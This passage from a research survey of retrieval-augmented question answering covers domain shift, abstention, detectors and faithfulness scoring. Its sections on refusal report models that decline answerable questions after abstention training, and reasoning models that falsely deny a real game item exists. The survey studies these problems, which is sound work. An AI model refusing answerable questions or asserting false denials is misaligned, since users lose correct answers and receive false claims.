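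A system with parts tuned for one domain may be more vulnerable to a shift than a general model. Search-R1, for example, learns by trial and error to write queries, read the results and answer, and training rewards it only when the final answer matches the reference answer. So it can learn habits that work only on questions like those it trained on.

In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide the work among three separately trained models: one writes new queries, one decides when there is enough evidence, and one answers. They trained on 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2Wiki, two multi-hop sets based on Wikipedia. They then tested TRIO and several other systems in an unfamiliar domain, using PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and a biomedical corpus of 270,000 documents.

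| System | Trained for retrieval tasks | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iter-RetGen | No | 0.335 | 0.165 | 0.716 |
| DRAG | No | 0.306 | 0.209 | 0.644 |
| Search-R1 | Yes | 0.412 | 0.430 | 0.568 |
| TRIO-4B | Yes | 0.417 | 0.437 | 0.666 |
| TRIO-8B | Yes | 0.435 | 0.471 | 0.766 |

Every system scored higher on PubMedQA, the new domain, than on the Wikipedia sets. But PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, which are much easier to guess than a name, so the change in ranking is more informative than the raw scores. Search-R1 beat Iter-RetGen by 8 points on HotpotQA and 26 on 2Wiki, but lost to it by 15 on PubMedQA. Iter-RetGen needs no training and uses each draft answer to search again. Both systems answered the same questions and searched the same corpus, so the difficulty of the new domain can't explain the reversal by itself.

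Biomedicine may not be the reason, however, because the type of answer and the number of steps a question requires also changed. SuRe, another untrained method, scored 0.256, below the one-third expected from guessing randomly among three answers, probably because it often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

Training in the right domain appears to help. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) used Search-R1's method to train Qwen2.5 models on almost 55,000 biomedical questions, such as which gene is mutated in childhood retinoblastoma, with 16 million abstracts to search. The trained agents beat untrained retrieval methods built on the same models. However, the answer to each question is a single name, so the result doesn't show what a biomedically trained agent would score on PubMedQA. Without that score, nobody can calculate Search-R1's target drop.

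Search-R1 may also be unusually sensitive to poor search results. When Ren and colleagues replaced three of the five retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, Search-R1's score on MuSiQue, another Wikipedia set, fell from 0.184 to 0.014, while TRIO-8B's fell only from 0.186 to 0.135. A general retriever may return more irrelevant passages from a biomedical corpus, which would hurt Search-R1 more than the others.

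Training on search may weaken other skills. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a model that improved on all five search tests after training only on search. But its scores fell on most general tests, with drops of 8 points on a mathematics test and 3.3 points on a set of difficult science questions.

TRIO-8B's result shows that training doesn't have to cause poor transfer, although TRIO-8B beat the untrained Iter-RetGen by only 5 points and TRIO-4B lost to Iter-RetGen. How a model is trained seems to matter. TRIO's answering model first trains with few passages and a reward for concise, exact answers, then with more passages and a reward that also credits completeness. Using only the second stage lowered scores by 5.9% on the two training datasets and by 17.0% on two other Wikipedia datasets, even though rewards during training were higher. This suggests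 that the model had adapted too closely to its training questions.

Other trained components give mixed results. *RVR* (2026) reports that a retriever fine-tuned on one question set did worse than the original version on two others. But in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a component trained in four domains to decide when to ask the user for clarification kept its lead over general models in two new ones, banking and telecommunications. The variety of its training data may have helped, and deciding whether a question is ambiguous may also depend less on the subject than retrieval does.

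### The same questions with and without local training

*ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides the in-domain comparison that TRIO's biomedical test lacks. ReFilter is a small trained module that changes how the reader uses documents. It turns each token in the passages into a list of numbers, weights it according to the question, and adds the weighted total to the reader's internal numbers, instead of placing the passages in the prompt. The reader itself doesn't change.

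The researchers trained one version on the training questions of each target dataset and another on 150,000 general examples. They tested both on the same questions with Wikipedia as the corpus, so the difference is a target drop. The scores are average F1 on four sets of general-knowledge questions:

| Reader | Passages in the prompt, no training | ReFilter, target training | ReFilter, general training | Target drop |
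|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 2.9 |

General training gave lower scores for all four readers on all four datasets. The drops were modest but removed much or all of the module's advantage. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 14B, the generally trained filter did slightly worse than putting the passages in the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe ReFilter as the best method under transfer, but there they compare it only with other trained methods.

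The shift is also mild, because all four test datasets contain general questions and the general training data include examples from KILT, which contains HotpotQA, one of the four. The drops might be larger in a field such as law.

ReFilter's biomedical test is a bigger domain shift, but it has no version of the module trained on medical data for comparison. Without medical training, ReFilter raised average accuracy on five medical sets by 1.0 to 2.8 points over ordinary retrieval. With Qwen2.5 14B, the average rose from 69.1% to 70.0%. That model already scored 68.0% without documents, so retrieval had little effect with or without ReFilter. The documents again came from Wikipedia, and a medical corpus might have made a larger difference.

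### Adapting while answering

Labelled questions from a new domain are expensive, so some researchers adapt the reader with the documents it retrieves. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call their method TTARAG. For each question, it does the following:

1. It restores the reader's original weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
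2. It splits each retrieved passage in two, usually at the first punctuation mark.
3. It trains the reader to predict the second part from the first part and the question, using three passages in the standard setting.
4. The adjusted reader answers the question with the retrieved passages in its prompt.

The training step minimises this quantity, where P is the probability that the reader assigns to the second part:

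loss = −Σ log P(second part | first part, question)

The correct continuation is already in the passage, so the method needs no answer key. The idea is that predicting specialist text makes the reader more familiar with the field's vocabulary and style. Sun and colleagues tested three older open models on 2,706 questions from CRAG and on two biomedical sets:

| Reader | CRAG, before | CRAG, after | BioASQ, before | BioASQ, after | PubMedQA, before | PubMedQA, after |
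|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8% | 31.9% | 55.6% | 75.0% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 30.5% | 54.1% | 71.8% | 47.6% | 54.0% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 22.0% | 25.7% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 19.8% | 44.8% |

The gains were 2 to 4 points on CRAG and 6 to 25 on the biomedical sets, but it is less clear that they came from learning about a domain. ChatGLM3's largest gain on CRAG, 4.7 points, was in the open category, which has no special subject. Before adaptation, it scored 19.8% on PubMedQA, well below random guessing, so adaptation may have mainly taught it to give a usable answer. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step raised its CRAG score to 31.6%, almost as much as adaptation did, but had little effect on BioASQ.

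Adaptation increased the average time per question from 0.36 to 2.45 seconds, while step-by-step reasoning took 4.32 seconds. Adaptation also trains the reader model on whatever the search returns, so an outdated passage would affect the model's weights as well as its prompt.

The same study provides more evidence that general training for retrieval can transfer poorly. Three models built on Llama 2 and trained to use retrieved documents scored 19.8% to 26.1% on CRAG, compared with 27.8% for the ordinary Llama 2 chat model. One of them, RAAT, beat the chat model on BioASQ by 11 points, so the effect depends on the test.

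Sun and colleagues didn't train any reader on labelled questions from the target domains, so their results show that adaptation can raise scores, but not how much of the gap to a reader trained on such questions it closes. On CRAG's finance questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.4% correctly before adaptation and only 20.1% after. Some of the remaining failures come from the search, since the top five web pages contained the needed information for only about 69% of CRAG questions overall.

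## Whether models decline to answer when evidence is old or the domain is new

A system that lacks the answer can avoid an error by declining to answer. On HoH, Llama 3.1 70B rarely declined when an outdated passage misled it. To decline when it should, a system needs some sign that its answer is likely to be wrong, and both old evidence and new domains can make such signs misleading.

### Confidence, coverage and risk

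Selective answering uses a confidence score and a threshold. The system gives an answer if its score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model produces five answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Right |
| B | 0.90 | Right |
| C | 0.80 | Wrong |
| D | 0.70 | Right |
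| E | 0.60 | Wrong |

With a threshold of 0.85, the system gives only A and B, so coverage is 40% and risk is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 doubles coverage to 80% but raises the risk to 25%, because one of the four answers is wrong. Without a threshold, the system answers everything and gets 40% wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, three right and two wrong answers form six pairs, and only D and C are in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

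Calibration, unlike AUROC, measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The five answers above have an average confidence of 0.79, but only 60% are right, so the model is overconfident. Halving every score would make it underconfident but leave the AUROC at 0.83. Calibration matters when a developer calculates the threshold. For example, the penalised score's break-even point of one half works as a threshold only if the scores are calibrated.

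### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) introduced the test that later work builds on. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other question sets. The model received the passage with each question, so the test involved no search.

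BERT's probabilities were a poor guide to when it should abstain, although they worked fairly well when all the questions came from one source. At a probability of 0.6, its answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore either allows too many errors on unfamiliar questions or withholds too many correct answers on SQuAD. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would also lose many correct answers, because BERT still answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar sets.

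The researchers then trained a second, small model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus 1,600 questions from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one in the test.

| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
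|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Most of the gain came from using a calibrator at all. Examples from another domain added 2.4 points at 80% accuracy, and they helped most when the two unfamiliar sets were similar, such as when both used web snippets.

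All the questions in this test had an answer in the passage. When Kamath and colleagues tried the calibrator on questions whose passage lacked the answer, it reached only 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common outcome. Predicting when a model will misread a passage is apparently a different skill from detecting that the passage lacks the answer.

### Facts newer than the documents

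*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether models notice missing evidence. It uses the wiki for the video game Minecraft, which stores dated versions of its pages. Because the game keeps gaining new items, the researchers can choose a date and ask about items added later.

Their corpus contains 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Another 170 pages, created between April 2025 and September 2026, supply the facts for unanswerable questions, and the retriever can't search them. The researchers built the questions as follows:

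1. Qwen3.5 122B writes a short scenario from the older pages, such as a player riding a horse towards a fence gate.
2. A program picks a passage related to the scenario. It takes the passage from the older pages for an answerable question and from the newer ones for an unanswerable question.
3. Qwen lists facts that are new in that passage, and the program picks one. Qwen then writes a question with that fact as the answer.
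4. Gemma 4 31B reads the most relevant older passages. It keeps an answerable question only if they contain the answer, and an unanswerable one only if they neither state the fact nor answer the question.

The researchers also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

These steps show what the documents contain, but a model might know a newer fact from training. The researchers therefore collected the published end dates of the models' training data and asked every model the 300 unanswerable questions without documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data end in June 2024, so it must have guessed, for example by assuming that a new copper tool works like an iron one. Since no other model beat that score, the researchers found no sign that any had learned the newer pages. However,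 this check would miss a model that had learned a few pages but guessed less often.

One unanswerable question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents didn't contain the answer, which counts as a correct abstention. Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, invented a value of 8; the correct value is 4. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game". The researchers call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because an item missing from old documents may exist now.

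### More searching, fewer abstentions

The researchers ran 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, for 40 configurations in all. Models answered without documents, with five passages from one search, or with up to two further rounds of searching when they judged the passages insufficient. The correct abstention rate covers only the unanswerable questions, and the last two columns only the answerable ones:

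| Model | Correct abstention, no documents | One search | Repeated search | Questions attempted, one search | Accuracy, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
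| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning off | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |
| Average of 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% | 97.3% | 68.5% |

Models declined to answer more often when they were given documents, even though the documents lacked the answer. Documents that list four kinds of horse armour but not copper may make the gap obvious. The prompts could also have contributed, because the one with documents included a ready-made sentence for saying that the documents lacked the answer.

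Repeated searching removed 10 points of that gain and raised average accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after a single search. After searching again, it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. Longer prompts probably explain part of the decline. Across 11 models, correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searching.

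Larger and newer models didn't abstain correctly more often, although larger ones answered more accurately. Without documents, switching on reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 points on average, often because models denied the question's premise instead of abstaining. If denials also count as abstentions, reasoning makes almost no difference, while retrieval still raises the rate from 49.5% to 70.2% and repeated searching still lowers it to 63.9%. The stricter scoring rule seems right for users, since telling someone that a real item doesn't exist is an error. But the prompt didn't include a warning that the game might have changed since the documents were written, and adding one might have prevented many denials.

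Language models wrote, checked and graded nearly everything in this benchmark. The judge that labelled responses agreed with the majority of three students on 96% of 70 responses, though the students agreed only moderately with one another. Average scores from the three accuracy judges differed by up to 12.1 points, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages. Gemma 4 31B may have had an advantage, because the benchmark kept only questions that Gemma had already correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable from the documents.

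The results come from one well-maintained wiki about a game, and none of the 27 models is among the strongest of late 2026. The questions also exclude pages that existed before the cut-off and changed after it, so the documents are incomplete but contain no outdated answers. Abstaining is probably harder when an old page plainly states one.

### A detector that fails on new sources

Developers can also leave the decision to a separate detector that estimates whether the documents support an answer. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds one that needs little computation, using features such as the share of the answer's words that are missing from the documents, the length of both texts, and whether the numbers match. Logistic regression, a statistical model, weights these features and adds them into a risk score. The detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives an unsupported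 answer a higher risk score than a supported one.

On HaluBench, a set of 14,900 answers from six sources, the detector reached 0.879 when its training and test data both included every source. The researchers then trained it on five sources and tested it on the sixth. They compared it with a rule that needs no training and uses only the share of missing words:

| Source left out | Missing words only | Detector trained on the other five |
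|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.894 | 0.492 |
| covidQA | 0.731 | 0.594 |
| RAGTruth | 0.702 | 0.218 |
| PubMedQA | 0.540 | 0.487 |
| DROP | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| FinanceBench | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| Average | 0.644 | 0.466 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned how answer format, word overlap and errors go together in particular sources. For example, if long answers are usually unsupported in the training sources but supported in a new one, a weight that gives long answers a higher risk score will push the ranking the wrong way. On RAGTruth, reversing the detector's ranking would have scored 0.782, but a developer would need labelled examples from RAGTruth to know to do that. The detector averaged 0.515 on the other five sources, so it was mostly useless there too.

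The fall from 0.879 to 0.466 somewhat overstates the effect of the shift. The higher figure pools all the sources, so a detector can score better by recognising a source where unsupported answers are common. The lower figure averages separate scores for each source, so recognising the source doesn't help. The missing-word rule involves no training, yet its score also falls, from 0.761 to 0.644, when the sources are scored separately instead of pooled.

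A few labels from the new source recovered most of the lost performance. The researchers retrained the detector from scratch on examples from the new source alone, and average AUROC was 0.639 with 25 labelled answers, 0.665 with 50, 0.675 with 100 and 0.685 with 200. From the labels, the detector learns whether each feature should raise or lower its score in that source. But the missing-word rule reaches 0.644 with no labels, so 200 labels improved on it by only about 0.04. The experiment changed the source but not the date, so it doesn't show whether a detector gets worse as a collection ages.

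A model's own probabilities can fail in a similar way when the search finds too little. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) studied perplexity, which is high when a model finds the words of an answer unlikely. Across four small models and two question sets, perplexity separated supported answers from those with an altered detail, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. When the models received only one passage and answered freely, the AUROC fell to 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on one set and 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on the other. With a second passage, it rose to about 0.75 for both.

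With one passage, the models often supplied missing information from memory, and they can assign a high probability to a remembered answer whether or not the passage supports it. The 0.200 is imprecise because only 7 of the 100 answers used to calculate it were supported. Ansari and Agrahari didn't test outdated passages, but those could be worse still because they would make the superseded answer appear both likely and supported.

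### Refusing too often

A model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, so tests of abstention also have to count the questions a model declines but could have answered. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, first sampled each model's answers without documents to see which questions it could answer. They then added ten passages and measured over-refusal, the share of those questions that the model now declined.

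Irrelevant passages caused over-refusal even before any special training. Qwen2.5 7B declined none of the questions it knew when it had no documents, but 35.5% of them when all ten passages were irrelevant. The researchers then compared several kinds of training. R-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. In-context fine-tuning also puts passages into the training prompts. In this table, a response counts as good if it is a right answer or a proper refusal:

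| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant passages | Good responses, ten irrelevant passages | Good responses, one useful passage and nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| In-context, useful passages | 0% | 40.0% | 82.7% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal, but it still raised the share of good responses because the model also declined more questions it didn't know the answer to. Training with irrelevant passages worked best when the search had failed and worst when a useful passage was present. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it can't answer from memory may ignore a document that could supply the answer. Training with useful passages eliminated over-refusal, but only because the model stopped refusing altogether.

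Irrelevant passages also worsened calibration. The researchers asked a small Llama model each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten was useful.

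Zhou, Huang and colleagues propose comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the documents before deciding whether to abstain. If the model is confident on its own and the documents only make it less certain, the system uses the answer from memory. In tests with ten irrelevant passages, on a model trained on such passages, this method reduced over-refusal from 46.2% to 17.6% and raised good responses from 67.3% to 72.9%, compared with a simple confidence threshold. Like other methods that favour the model's memory, it would be risky when facts change.

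DeclineCraft shows a similar tradeoff. Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained to abstain when its documents lack the answer, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model averaged 43.2% accuracy on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align declined. Instructions can have the same effect as training. When Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro told six models to answer only from a single retrieved passage, the models declined at least 93% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones.

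### Less certain wording

Instead of declining to answer, a model can give an answer and say that it is unsure. Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000* tests whether models do this when their sources get worse. It has 500 questions in ten subject areas. Each question comes with one clear and one ambiguous set of sources, so a model gives 1,000 responses. An Ambiguity Sensitivity Index measures whether confidence falls and hedging rises when ambiguous sources replace clear ones for the same question.

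In *BLUFF-1000*, tests of seven models suggested that how confidently they worded their answers didn't follow the quality of the sources. The project page calls this a "fundamental misalignment", but the abstract describes the results as initial indications that are "not definitive". The abstract's description is preferable, partly because one of the measures doesn't quite fit the aim. The Verbal Uncertainty Index rewards hedges on wrong answers and penalizes them on right ones, so a model that correctly chooses between two conflicting sources gets a lower score if it hedges, even though hedging is reasonable in that case.

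The benchmark varies the clarity of its sources, not their age. An outdated guideline can still be clear, so even a model that hedged whenever its sources were ambiguous might repeat the old advice without expressing doubt.

### Faithful to an outdated source

Many developers check answers for faithfulness, which means that the retrieved documents support what the answer says. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing company question-answering systems, includes a typical check. A language model receives the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, and splits the answer into claims. The score is:

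faithfulness = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) ÷ all claims

Suppose someone asks in 2022 which team Peter Sagan rides for, and the search returns only a 2019 race report. The answer "Bora-Hansgrohe" contains one claim, which the report supports, so its faithfulness score is 100%. If the model ignored the report and correctly answered "TotalEnergies" from memory, the score would be zero. An outdated answer can therefore score higher than a correct one. A better judge model wouldn't solve this, because the judge is only asked to compare the answer with the passages and isn't given an evaluation date.

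The prompt for such a check in *WinSyn* states that the score doesn't measure factual correctness, and *Orbit AI* (2026) scores correctness and faithfulness separately for the same reason. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that a system can score high on faithfulness while citing the wrong sources. It therefore multiplies faithfulness by the share of the correct sources that the system cited. That would catch the 2019 report, but only if the benchmark already lists the correct sources.

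Checking whether a document is relevant misses the same problem, since the race report is about the right subject. Yadav added a language model to MemStrata to check relevance, which made answers slower and no more accurate on facts that hadn't changed. By contrast, removing the step that retires superseded facts cut accuracy on changing facts from 99% to 33%, which is about as accurate as ordinary retrieval.

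To catch outdated answers, a check would need the period when each claim is true as well as the passage that supports it, and a document's date is a poor substitute for that period. Models can use an expiry date when the prompt states one, as Qwen2.5 72B did in tests by Ahmed and colleagues. But most documents don't include one, because their writers couldn't know when the information would go out of date.
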